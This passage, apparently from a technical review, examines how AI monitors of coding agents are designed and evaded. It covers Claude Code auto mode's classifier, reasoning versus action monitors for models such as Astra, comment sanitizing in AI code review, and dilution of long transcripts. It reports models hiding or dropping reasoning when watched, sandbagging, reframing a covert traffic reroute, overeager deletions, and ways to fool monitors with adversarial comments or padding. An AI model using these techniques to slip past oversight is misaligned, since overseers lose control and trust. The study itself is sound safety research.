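Removing Claude's prose stops Claude from persuading the classifier to approve an action. Otherwise, Claude might have written that the user had implicitly approved the deletion earlier, or that all the branches were its own, and the classifier would have had to judge whether that was true.

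Removing the tool results keeps instructions planted by third parties from reaching the classifier. Suppose a file tells Claude to send the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation", and Claude obeys. The classifier never sees the file, but it sees the command and can block it for sending secrets to an outside address when the user didn't ask for that. Claude still reads the file, so a separate detector scans tool results first and adds a warning if one looks like an attack.

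Claude still writes the tool calls, and a comment in a script or a reassuring file name could also mislead the classifier. The classifier's instructions are to judge what a command does, not how it looks. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can check the script's text in the earlier tool call. A downloaded program's text does not appear in any tool call, but a default rule blocks running code from outside repositories.

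### Showing the classifier more or less

Anthropic also tried showing the classifier other views of the session. Adding Claude's messages and the tool results made the classifier perform worse on a set of overeager actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and makes Claude's framing less likely to influence the decision.

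If length was the problem, a classifier that handles long texts better might benefit from the full transcript, whereas a framing problem would persist however well the classifier processes text. The test doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show whether the messages or the tool results hurt performance, because Anthropic added them together.

The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. For example, a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project, is alarming if it was Claude's idea but acceptable if the user requested it, and only the user's messages show which. Anthropic chose to show the classifier both user messages and tool calls, and published no figures for the other options.

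### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic did publish error rates for the version it released.

| Test set | Error | Stage 1 alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

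Stage 2 reviews only what stage 1 has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything that stage 1 missed. The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

These figures describe the whole pipeline, including its rules, its two stages and the model behind it. They don't isolate the effect of withholding Claude's prose and the tool results, because there are no matching figures for the same pipeline with both left in.

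In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push. Withholding Claude's reasoning removes its claims about consent, but the classifier can still mistake the user's own loose wording for consent.

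Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared auto mode's classifier with human reviewers. An outside company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

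The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. Still, the gap is large enough to show that auto mode is a better safeguard than a person who approves requests out of habit. It is weak evidence about the effect of withholding, because a classifier that read Claude's explanations might also have caught most of these obvious commands.

The same is true of a prompt injection test by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

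### Losing track of where a detail came from

Withholding tool results also hides where the details in a command came from. In another incident, a user told Claude to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. Claude listed the cluster's jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the delete command names "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found the name in the list or made it up.

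The missing reply might have shown that the user had only one job, which would make Claude's deletion reasonable, or that abc123 belonged to a colleague. Auto mode blocks actions based on such guesses, so the user loses a little time in the first case and the colleague keeps their work in the second. Anthropic accepts that the monitor lacks this information because withholding it protects against injected instructions.

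The same problem arises when Claude checks whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's configuration guide says that the classifier receives the command Claude ran, but not its output. If the user says in the chat that the repository is public, the classifier can take that into account.

### Context that the agent didn't write

A monitor can be given more information without seeing more of the agent's own account of its actions. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment, such as whether a repository is public, the project's state in Git (the version-control system) and rules for handling data.

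The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a second set that Anthropic never saw. On the second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Context was the main change but not necessarily the only one, so some of the improvement may have other causes.

This result is consistent with the March finding that a fuller transcript made the classifier worse, because a different party controls the added text in each case.

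| Information | Who can influence it | Does the classifier read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the chat | The user | Yes |
| List of trusted repositories, domains and storage | The user or the company's administrators | Yes |
| Git status, and whether a push goes to a public repository | Mostly the state of the project | Yes |
| Project instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md | Anyone who can edit the project | Yes |
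| Auto mode settings stored in the project folder | Anyone who can edit the project | No |
| Output of Claude's commands | Authors of files, websites and other programs | No |
| Claude's explanations | Claude | No |

The classifier ignores auto mode settings in the project folder because a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own permissions. It does read the same CLAUDE.md that Claude reads, even though a stranger's project can include one. Claude can also partly influence git status by choosing the file names it lists, but a file name leaves much less room for persuasion than a paragraph of explanation.

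Claude's words can also reach a classifier as if they were the user's. When Claude delegates work to another agent, that agent receives Claude's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks authorized. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when Claude delegates the work, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison.

### What only the reasoning reveals

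Withholding a model's reasoning hurts monitoring more when whether an action is misbehavior depends on why the model took it. For example, a model that deliberately answers a question wrongly produces the same text as one that made a mistake.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released part of a test suite that OpenAI had developed for its 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. In some of the tests, the researchers run a model many times on the same problem, with and without a change to the prompt, such as an added hint. If p₀ is the share of runs that show a certain behavior without the change and p₁ the share with it, the total effect is:

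TE = p₁ − p₀

The change accounts for a share TE/p₁ of the behavior in the altered runs. If a hint raises the frequency of one answer from 10% to 40%, the effect is 30 percentage points, so the hint accounts for three quarters of those answers. Because the answers are identical, a monitor that sees only them can't tell which ones the hint produced. If the model mentions the hint in its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning can identify those answers.

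*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors did much worse when they saw only actions than when they saw only reasoning or everything. Looped models pass text through the same layers several times. In selected examples from a small model, adding loops made the final answers shorter and left out the cue that had influenced them, though the reasoning still mentioned it. The "action" in these tests is a written answer, which gives a monitor much less evidence than a command that deletes a database.

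Results from tests with agents are more mixed. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), access to an agent's reasoning helped the monitor when the agent openly described a secret side task in its reasoning but left no trace of it in its tool calls. The researchers still showed the monitor only the agent's actions in their main setup, because reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect why the agent acted.

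### Three views of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI compares monitors that see different information when it releases a model. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes its definitions. OpenAI's action-only monitor reads tool outputs, which is an important difference from Anthropic's Claude Code classifier, which doesn't read them.

| Monitor | Reasoning | Tool calls | Tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reasoning only | Yes | No | No |
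| OpenAI, action only | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, full context | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code classifier | No | Yes | No |

All four also see the user's request. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show that what the monitor should see depends on the type of misconduct and on what the model knows about the monitor.

In one test, researchers instructed Astra to break into a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract attacks. When they didn't mention a monitor, the reasoning-only monitor caught every successful attack. When they told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, that monitor's recall fell substantially, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Astra wrote less reasoning, and none in some successful attacks. The full-context monitor still caught every attack, which OpenAI attributes to how incriminating the actions were.

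The result was quite different when researchers told models to do badly on purpose on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and to avoid detection by a monitor that checked only their reasoning for deliberate failure. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. The monitor's recall was nearly 100% for Sol but below 11% for Astra. A model's reasoning is almost the only evidence of deliberate failure in this task, and Astra could keep that evidence out of its reasoning.

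OpenAI also ran part of its regular monitoring system on the full record of these sessions, and that system's recall was close to zero for both models. The specialized monitor had found clearly incriminating evidence in Sol's reasoning, so access to the right evidence wasn't enough. The regular monitor looks for misconduct in general and apparently didn't treat a deliberately wrong answer as something to flag.

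Giving a monitor the full context doesn't make up for all of the information lost from the model's reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that full-context monitoring was also significantly less effective for Astra than for Sol at most output lengths.

### How reasoning persuades a monitor

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) measured how often a model's reasoning turns a monitor's correct verdict into a wrong one. Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B, a small open model, one of five habits, such as complying with harmful requests or preferring an immediate reward to a larger one later. They then gave the model written principles that required the opposite.

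As training progressed, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly argued that it was following them. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning. In one case, the principles told the model to choose the greatest long-term benefit, but it recommended the immediate reward and played down the larger one by suggesting that it might not be needed in a year.

The monitor was an untrained copy of the same small model. It judged each answer twice, once with only the principles and the answer, and once with the reasoning added. Howe and Carroll counted the cases in which the monitor caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the answer when it also saw the reasoning. That number rose during training in all five settings.

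The reasoning misled a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, much less often, in no more than two of about 60 cases, however long the model had trained. Howe and Carroll point out that companies often use small monitors to save time and money. Passing doubtful cases to a larger monitor doesn't solve the problem, because the small monitor won't classify a case as doubtful if the reasoning has misled it.

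Howe and Carroll counted the violations that the small monitor missed because of the reasoning, but not those that it caught only because of the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the monitor was worse overall with the reasoning. The tasks favor withholding the reasoning, since the answer alone usually shows whether the model chose the option that the principles required. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once.

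Nobody trained the model to fool a monitor, and its reasoning may have accurately described how it reached its answer. Testing whether the reasoning is faithful might therefore not reveal the problem.

Stronger monitors can also fail when they read the model's full context. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, researchers told Astra to carry out legitimate work while also moving some of a model's traffic to an unmonitored system. Astra described the move as an isolated, narrowly scoped change that left normal routing as it was, and the full-context monitor didn't flag it. This was one selected example, and it doesn't show whether the monitor would have flagged the action without Astra's description.

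*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers publish results for monitors with all three views and include a test with biased reasoning. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already publish some such comparisons, but their tasks and measures differ too much to compare figures across companies.

### Running separate monitors for reasoning and actions

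A developer can use more than one view. Anthropic describes blocking actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. A model that hides its intentions may still trigger a rule when it acts, and monitoring reasoning may reveal the intentions behind actions that look harmless.

Suppose one monitor reads only actions and has recall a, another reads only reasoning and has recall r, and the system raises an alarm if either of them does. If their misses are independent, the combined recall is:

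1 − (1 − a)(1 − r)

If the action monitor catches 80% of misconduct and the reasoning monitor catches 50% (both invented values), together they catch 90%, assuming their misses are independent. That assumption is optimistic because both monitors catch blatant misconduct more easily than subtle misconduct. At worst, the reasoning monitor catches nothing new and recall stays at 80%. The combined false-positive rate can rise even if recall doesn't, up to the sum of the two monitors' rates.

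Monitors that read an agent's reasoning and actions separately can't connect a harmless-looking thought with a harmless-looking action. Suppose an agent notes in its reasoning that a folder holds the only copy of the customer records, which is harmless by itself, and then deletes the folder. A monitor that sees only the command may mistake the deletion for routine cleanup, while a full-context monitor could see that the agent knowingly destroyed the records.

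The developer could add a full-context monitor and let it raise alarms but not cancel the action monitor's. Incriminating reasoning could then trigger an alarm. An excuse might stop the full-context monitor from raising one, but it couldn't undo a block by the action monitor. By contrast, auto mode's second stage can only clear actions that the first stage flagged. Showing Claude's prose to the second stage is therefore particularly risky, because an excuse could directly release a dangerous command.

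Withholding a model's reasoning from a monitor also makes the monitor's verdicts safer to use as a training signal, because the monitor can't directly penalize reasoning it never reads. Training a model against a monitor that does read its reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions, as Davies and Bearman note, citing Baker and colleagues (2025).

If reasoning can never count in an agent's favor, an honest explanation can't clear up a false alarm. This seems to matter little in ordinary coding, where auto mode's second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% without reading Claude's explanations. It may matter more when a user gives an agent a broad goal and leaves it alone for hours, because the user's messages then give the monitor little information about any particular action.

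## Removing comments and descriptions before AI code review

Claude Code can withhold an agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier because the explanations and the commands arrive as separate messages. A source file mixes code with comments, sometimes on the same line, and even a variable's name can mislead a reader about what the variable holds. Commit messages and the pull request's title and description add more explanation.

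### What runs and what describes

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) distinguish two channels in source code: the structure that determines how the program behaves, and the names and comments that convey its purpose to human readers. A sanitizer for code review is meant to remove the second channel and leave the first intact, but some parts of a code change belong to both.

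| Part of a code change | Does it affect what the program does? | What can a sanitizer do with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statements and expressions | Yes | Leave them alone |
| Messages that the program prints or logs | Yes, they are part of its output | Remove them only by changing the program |
| Names of variables and functions | Usually not | Replace them with placeholders |
| Comments | Rarely | Delete them |
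| Commit messages and pull-request text | No | Delete them |

A few comments affect the program. In Go, for example, a comment at the top of a file can determine whether the compiler includes the file. If a sanitizer deletes that comment, the reviewer can't tell under what conditions the code will run.

### What each removal leaves

This invented Python function decides how much money a shop returns to a customer:

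```python
def refund( order, days ):
    '''Refund orders in full for 30 days.'''
    # Support asked for one day of grace.
    if (days <= 31): return order.total
    return 0
```

The shop's rule is 30 days, and the comment explains why the code allows 31. If the sanitizer deletes the comment, the quoted description above it (the docstring) remains, because Python stores it as part of the function. The reviewer then sees a 30-day rule above a 31-day limit and has good reason to report a mistake.

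Instead of searching for comments, the sanitizer can parse the file and print it again. A parser converts the text into a syntax tree, a structured record of the program's statements, and a printer writes the tree back out in a standard layout. This is canonicalization for code. Python's parser discards comments, so they don't come back:

```python
def refund(order, days):
    """Refund orders in full for 30 days."""
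    if days <= 31:
        return order.total
    return 0
```

Deleting the docstring and replacing the names leaves only the structure:

```python
def f(var1, var2):
    if var2 <= 31:
        return var1.total
    return 0
```

The name `total` has to stay because other files may use it. The reviewer can no longer tell that the function concerns refunds or that 31 is a number of days, so the limit no longer looks like a mistake, and neither would a limit that was actually wrong.

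Parsing the code and reprinting it without comments is more reliable than searching for comment markers, since the same characters can appear inside quoted text, such as a web address. Reprinting can also correct a misleading layout. Indentation has no effect in C, so a line can appear to depend on the condition above it when it always runs. Reprinting indents that line correctly. However, a parser needs complete, valid code, and a pull request often shows only fragments. Reprinting also changes the line numbers, so the sanitizer must keep a record that links the reviewer's findings to the original lines.

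### How comments and names change a judge's verdict

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked LLM judges whether programs solved a given task, without running them. They took 200 problems in each of five languages, each with one correct and one wrong solution, and removed all comments. They then made changes that didn't affect what the programs did. The table gives GPT-4o's results for Python, counting a rejected program as flagged.

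| Change to the program | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 15.3% |
| Comment declaring the code correct | 51.0% | 7.8% |
| Comment suggesting an inexperienced author | 71.0% | 20.4% |
| Comments misdescribing the task | 82.5% | 39.5% |
| Variables renamed to random letters | 55.4% | 12.7% |

Every change moved both rates in the same direction. The gap between them stayed between 43 and 51 points, so the changes mainly affected how readily GPT-4o rejected programs and had less effect on how well it told correct programs from incorrect ones. If a monitor returns a score and a shift affects all programs alike, the operator could undo part of the shift by resetting the threshold. But an attacker who adds a comment to one program shifts the verdict on that program only, so the operator has no reason to reset the threshold.

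Stripping comments would have reversed the first three changes exactly, because the original programs had none. But a sanitizer that replaces names would itself shift the verdict. Across all the judges and languages, random 24-letter names made the verdict more lenient in 80% of cases. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names made the judge stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient. An operator who replaces names would therefore need to remeasure the reviewer's error rates with the chosen style of placeholder. The judges were all models from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be less affected by such changes.

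Misleading text can also sit in parts of a program that comment stripping leaves alone. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 17 models predict what short programs would output, after parsing and reprinting every program to get a clean baseline. When the models answered without reasoning first, misleading comments lowered their accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points and misleading print statements by 13.3. A sanitizer that strips comments would leave the print statements in place. In a separate test, adding code that never runs lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, and reprinting a program doesn't remove that code either.

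Replacing misleading names with neutral placeholders may do as much harm as leaving them in. Le and colleagues gave four models a prediction task with placeholders and with names that implied the wrong behavior. On 37 complex classes (units of code that group related functions), placeholders reduced accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and misleading names by 4.0. On 96 solutions to programming contests, placeholders reduced it by 7.0 points and misleading names by only 3.2. Names chosen to deceive a particular reviewer might do more damage, but these results give little reason to rename everything by default. Having a model choose better names isn't dependable either. According to *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a model that reconstructs scrambled code tends to keep names that are wrong but plausible.

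### Can a false comment hide a vulnerability?

Judging whether a program solves a task is not the same as looking for a security hole. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested the second directly. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java, each with one known vulnerability. They came in up to eight versions, with identical code but different comments:

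- no comments
- accurate comments, including warnings about the vulnerability
- neutral comments that don't mention security
- misleading comments that subtly misdescribe the code
- adversarial comments meant to stop the reviewer from reporting the vulnerability
- three more elaborate adversarial versions, for the first 30 programs only

Five commercial and three open models produced 9,366 reviews of the programs. A review counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the right type of vulnerability. The main analysis compared programs with no comments to programs with the standard adversarial comments.

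| Model | Detection, no comments | Detection, adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
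| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The last two columns count the programs on which the result changed when the comments were present. If the comments made no difference, new misses and new catches should be about equally common. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from that, and the departure was not statistically significant for any of the eight models (all p > 0.21). Together, the models had 48 new misses and 53 new catches.

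The test could have failed to detect a small effect. Thornton calculates that even five new misses with no new catches would have given p = 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Each model also reviewed each version only once per prompt, so some of the changes are probably random. Still, the adversarial comments clearly didn't cause the large drop in detection they were meant to cause.

The three elaborate versions at first seemed to improve detection, with rates of 95.5% to 100%, probably because the first 30 programs were easier. Those programs included no Java, and models detected 98.0% of their vulnerabilities without comments, compared with 90.5% for the other 70. Elaborate comments were no better at hiding vulnerabilities than simple ones.

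The models missed some vulnerabilities regardless of the comments. In one program, the time taken to check a login reveals secret information, and four of the five commercial models missed this in the uncommented code. Sanitizing can't fix this kind of error, because the comments didn't cause it.

### Comparing four defenses

Thornton then tested four defenses with four of the commercial models, in another 4,646 reviews.

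| What the reviewer received | Detection overall | Detection by DeepSeek Chat | Earlier misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial comments, no defense | 92.5% | 93.0% | – |
| Code with comments stripped | 93.2% | 89.0% | 17 of 57 |
| Code with comments, then without, in two readings | 96.1% | 94.5% | 20 of 57 |
| Code and static-analysis findings | 96.9% | 96.6% | 27 of 57 |
| Code and a warning about suspicious comments | 95.1% | 92.8% | 0 of 57 |

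Thornton advises against stripping comments, largely because DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93.0% to 89.0% without them. Thornton's explanation is that weaker models need the context that comments provide. But 89.0% is also DeepSeek's rate on the uncommented programs in the main test. The fall is the same four-point difference, based on six changed results, that Thornton had already found not to be statistically significant (p = 0.219), so it is weak evidence that stripping does harm.

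The overall figures are also less precise than they look. Stripping the comments should leave almost exactly the uncommented program, yet Claude Opus 4.6 detected 96.9% of vulnerabilities in the stripped programs of the defense test and 95.0% in the uncommented programs of the main test. Sonar Pro detected 91.0% and 96.1%. Chance probably explains part of these differences. The mix of programs may also contribute, because the defense tests covered several kinds of adversarial comment, some of which existed only for the 30 easier programs. The difference between 92.5% with no defense and 93.2% with stripping is too small to show that stripping helps.

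Static analysis, which looks for known patterns of error in code without running it, produced the best result. Thornton put the tools' findings into the reviewer's prompt and asked the reviewer to check whether each was real, which is easier than searching the whole program. Like decoding, static analysis adds no information but makes the information in the code easier to use.

However, the test favored this defense. Thornton had confirmed in advance that static analysis could find every vulnerability in the collection, so a correct hint was always possible. The benefit should be smaller for flaws that static analysis misses. Many static analysis tools also let programmers silence a warning with a comment in the file, and the operator should turn that feature off if an untrusted agent wrote the file.

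This study does not show how many false alarms each defense would cause, because every program was vulnerable. A reviewer that listed all the common vulnerabilities for every file would have scored close to 100%. Reading the code twice and keeping all findings from both readings can only add alarms, and Thornton's figures count just the correct ones.

False alarms can be very common in AI code review. In *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*, Rahman and Sakib (2026) tested five open models, one of them in two modes, on a program that moves assets between blockchains. They prepared a secure version and four versions with a planted flaw. When the code had no comments, five of the six model configurations reported a vulnerability in 93% to 100% of the runs on the secure version. Some of those reports may have identified real weaknesses that the researchers hadn't planted, but a model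 that reports vulnerabilities this often does little to help a developer decide what to merge.

### Writers who revise their text

Thornton used comments fixed in advance, but two later studies looked at writers who adapt to the reviewer. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that removing pull-request descriptions, commit messages and comments restored detection to its level without manipulation. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that removing only the comments that a reader can't verify from the code made reviewers much more resilient.

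These results are compatible with Thornton's. Fixed text mostly failed in the two later studies too, so the main difference is that the attackers in those studies could learn from the reviewer's responses. Thornton notes that the study leaves out adaptive attackers. Stripping also had little room to help in Thornton's test because the attacks barely worked, while the attacks in the later studies did a great deal of damage.

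Program size probably matters too. Most of Thornton's programs were self-contained and between 15 and 60 lines long, so a reviewer could compare a comment with all the relevant code. In a large project, a function's safety may depend on files the reviewer hasn't read, and a false comment about those files is much harder to catch.

Whether to strip comments therefore depends on who wrote the code and how much feedback they had. Suppose stripping comments lowers recall by 4 points on ordinary flawed code (DeepSeek's apparent loss) and raises it by 40 points (an invented figure) when an adaptive writer wrote the comments. By the break-even formula, stripping improves overall recall if more than 4/44 of the flawed changes, or one in eleven, come from adaptive writers. That is unlikely among trusted colleagues but quite possible in a public project that accepts changes from strangers. A coding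 agent trained against the reviewer's verdicts also counts as an adaptive writer.

### Removing only what the code can't confirm

Selective removal is meant to avoid the drawbacks of deleting every comment. A separate model reads each comment next to the code and decides whether the visible code is enough to check it. The sanitizer keeps the comments that pass and deletes the rest. For example, it would keep a comment saying that a loop skips empty lines, because the reviewer can look at the loop, but delete one saying that another department has tested the function, because the code doesn't show whether that happened.

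The refund function shows the drawback. Its docstring passes the test because a reader can check the 30-day rule against the code, even though the two don't match. The comment about the day of grace fails because nothing in the code confirms what the support staff asked for. If the filter treats docstrings like comments, the reviewer sees the inaccurate description but not the true explanation. The filter will often remove true explanations, since code usually shows what a program does but rarely why someone wanted it that way. The comments it keeps are therefore mostly ones a careful reviewer could do without.

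The filter is a language model that reads the raw comments, so a writer could try to mislead it too. Wu and Nita-Rotaru did not test it against writers who knew about it and revised their comments to get past it.

### Telling a deliberate change from a mistake

A reviewer needs to know what a change is for to judge whether it is wrong. Raising a limit from 30 to 31 is a mistake if the programmer miscounted but correct if the shop changed its policy, and the code is the same either way. *LAURA* (2025) notes that human reviewers get this information from the pull request's title and description, and it proposes giving AI reviewers both texts, which metadata redaction removes.

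Names in code also help show what it is for. Le and colleagues asked four models to summarize the purpose of classes of code, and had GPT-4o, one of the four, score all the summaries out of 100. When placeholders replaced the names, GPT-4o's average score fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. In one example, GPT-4o recognized a Minesweeper game from the original code, but described the renamed version line by line without noticing that it was a game. A reviewer that doesn't recognize the game could still catch a division by zero, but would have trouble noticing that the code implements the game's rules incorrectly.

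Comments sometimes contain evidence of a flaw. When Rahman and Sakib reran their flawed programs with the original comments restored, the share of runs in which models named the planted flaw rose from 24% to 60%. Most of the gain came from comments that described the missing check. For one flaw that no comment mentioned, correct answers fell from 30 to 20 out of 600. The comments evidently revealed the answer, so the commented programs are a poor test of a model's skill at reading code. A monitor should still use whatever clues it gets.

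Removing comments can also remove evidence of a problem. If an agent describes a function as checking permissions and the function checks nothing, the contradiction may be a more serious warning than the missing check alone, because it suggests that the agent misunderstood or misrepresented its own work. A reviewer who receives only the stripped code sees an ordinary oversight. Reading both versions, as in Thornton's two-reading defense, preserves the contradiction, but the operator then needs a rule for combining the two verdicts.

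The reviewer can also learn the purpose of a change from someone other than its author. If a user asked a coding agent to extend the refund period by a day, the operator can give the reviewer that request and still withhold the agent's comments and commit message. Auto mode's classifier relies on the user's messages in the same way. A request can convey the overall goal, but it seldom covers every small decision the agent makes. If the agent found the day of grace in an old support ticket, the user may never have heard of it. The reviewer could then ask for the ticket, which the support staff wrote, and check the agent's explanation against it.

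## Truncating, splitting and summarizing long transcripts

A coding agent that works for several hours can leave a transcript of hundreds of thousands of words, and only a few lines may show misconduct. The transcript may not fit in the monitor's context window, the most text the monitor can read at once. Even if it fits, the monitor can miss them among so much harmless text. Developers therefore cut, split or summarize transcripts, which also determines what evidence the monitor gets.

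### How length affects monitors

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guards on short harmful or harmless passages placed inside Wikipedia text, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model as separate guards. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, recall on the harmful passages fell by about 50 percentage points on average. The table shows four of the guards.

| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words |
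|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

At the longest length, about 40% of WildGuard's answers broke the required format, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors. If a company treated unreadable verdicts as approvals, it would let these cases through, so it is safer to treat them as alarms or run the monitor again.

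Most of the loss came from dilution. Average recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1% when the researchers filled the text with harmless Wikipedia articles, but only from 85.4% to 67.5% when they filled it with copies of the harmful passage. A language model gives each part of its input a weight when it produces a verdict, and the weights add up to one. In the six guards whose weights the researchers examined, the weight on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew.

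Chat models used as monitors vary more. Xu's *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested whether seven models could tell that one customer's data had leaked to another, given two runs of the same session and a rule for comparing them. As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, five models held steady or improved, while two lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance. Their scores on short sessions did not predict these drops. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found no convincing link between how long a task takes a person and how easy it is to monitor, but METR thinks this is probably due to limitations such as its small set of tasks. A long task also doesn't always produce a long transcript.

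### Cloudflare's test on malicious scripts

Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its network and uses AI models to look for abuse. In March 2026 it found a script with thousands of lines of comments assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) added varying numbers of such comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, and had seven models review them in 18,400 calls.

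| Scripts | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Average without added comments | 67.3% |
| Comments make up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Comments make up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| File under 500 KB | Nearly 100% |
| File over 3 MB | 12% to 18% |

Twenty or fewer comments were enough to lower one weak model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. At 1,000 comments, several models treated the repetition itself as a sign of fraud, and some of the strongest models returned garbled text or refusals instead of a verdict.

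The figures for comment share are hard to interpret because they probably also reflect file size. Twenty comments are a tiny share of a 3 MB file but a much larger share of a short script, and the models did badly on large files with or without added comments. The 99% score is also less impressive than it looks because every script in the test was malicious. A model that flagged all heavily commented code would have scored just as well.

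Two problems affected the result for large files. The researchers had to truncate 47 scripts to fit the models' context windows, which may have removed some of the malicious code. The models also missed malicious code that was in the text they received, surrounded by thousands of lines from standard libraries.

Cloudflare recommends several kinds of preprocessing:

- Remove comments.
- When cutting a large script, keep the code that does the work and drop boilerplate and library code first.
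- Replace variable names with neutral ones.

It also advises asking the model narrow questions, such as whether a script is a phishing page, and comparing any claims of safety with what the code does. It gives no detection rates for scripts treated this way. The advice on cutting addresses the largest effect in the study, since removing only the comments may leave a 3 MB file close to 3 MB. But an attacker could hide malicious code inside a copy of a well-known library, so the sanitizer should drop library code only if it matches the published version.

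### Keeping the start or the end

The simplest way to shorten a transcript is to keep the first or last few thousand words. This removes any adversarial content from the rest, but also any misconduct. An attacker who knows the cutoff can add filler until the misconduct falls outside it.

The start of a transcript usually contains the user's request and the agent's first steps, but not the outcome. The end often contains the agent's report on its work. In the earlier example of the deleted test, a monitor that reads only the last 2,000 words may see the agent's report that all the tests pass, but not the earlier step where the agent deleted one to achieve this.

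Keeping both ends of a transcript and dropping the middle preserves the request and the outcome, but gives the monitored model an obvious place to hide misbehavior. Chen and colleagues found that even when guard models received the full text, their recall on user prompts was usually higher for passages at either end than in the middle. For chatbot responses, only the start had a clear advantage.

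Another of their experiments shows that shortening a text helps only if the harmful passage is kept. On texts of roughly 8,000 words or more, six guards flagged 47.8% of the harmful cases when they could read everything, 70.2% when they could read only the harmful passage, and 24.0% when they could read only an equal amount of random filler. The filler was harmless, so nothing the guards could read justified those flags, and some of the flags in the 70.2% may have been equally unfounded.

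A sanitizer can at least insert a note of how much text it cut and where, so that the monitor doesn't mistake a partial record for a complete one. The operator can also refuse automatic approval for any transcript over the limit, which takes away the reward for padding. Debate protocols often avoid the problem by setting word limits in advance.

### Splitting into overlapping windows

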